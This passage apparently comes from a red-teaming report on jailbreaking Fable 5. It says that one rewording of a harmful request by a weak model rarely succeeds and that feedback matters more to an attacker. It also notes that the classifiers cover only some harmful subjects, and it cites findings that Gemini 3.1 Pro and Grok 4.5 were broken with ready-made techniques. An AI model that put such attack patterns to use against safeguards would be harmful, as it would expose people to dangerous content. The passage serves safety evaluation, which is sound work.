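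The requests also ranged from copyright infringement to malware, and Fable 5's classifiers cover only a few of these subjects, so the results mostly test refusal training. They suggest that a single rewording by a weak model rarely gets harmful answers from Fable 5, and that feedback matters more to an attacker than the first rewording. They don't show how often the same rewording would get a request about biological weapons or hacking past the classifiers. Outside biology, this question is less important for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, because FAR.AI found that attackers could already break those models with ready-made techniques.
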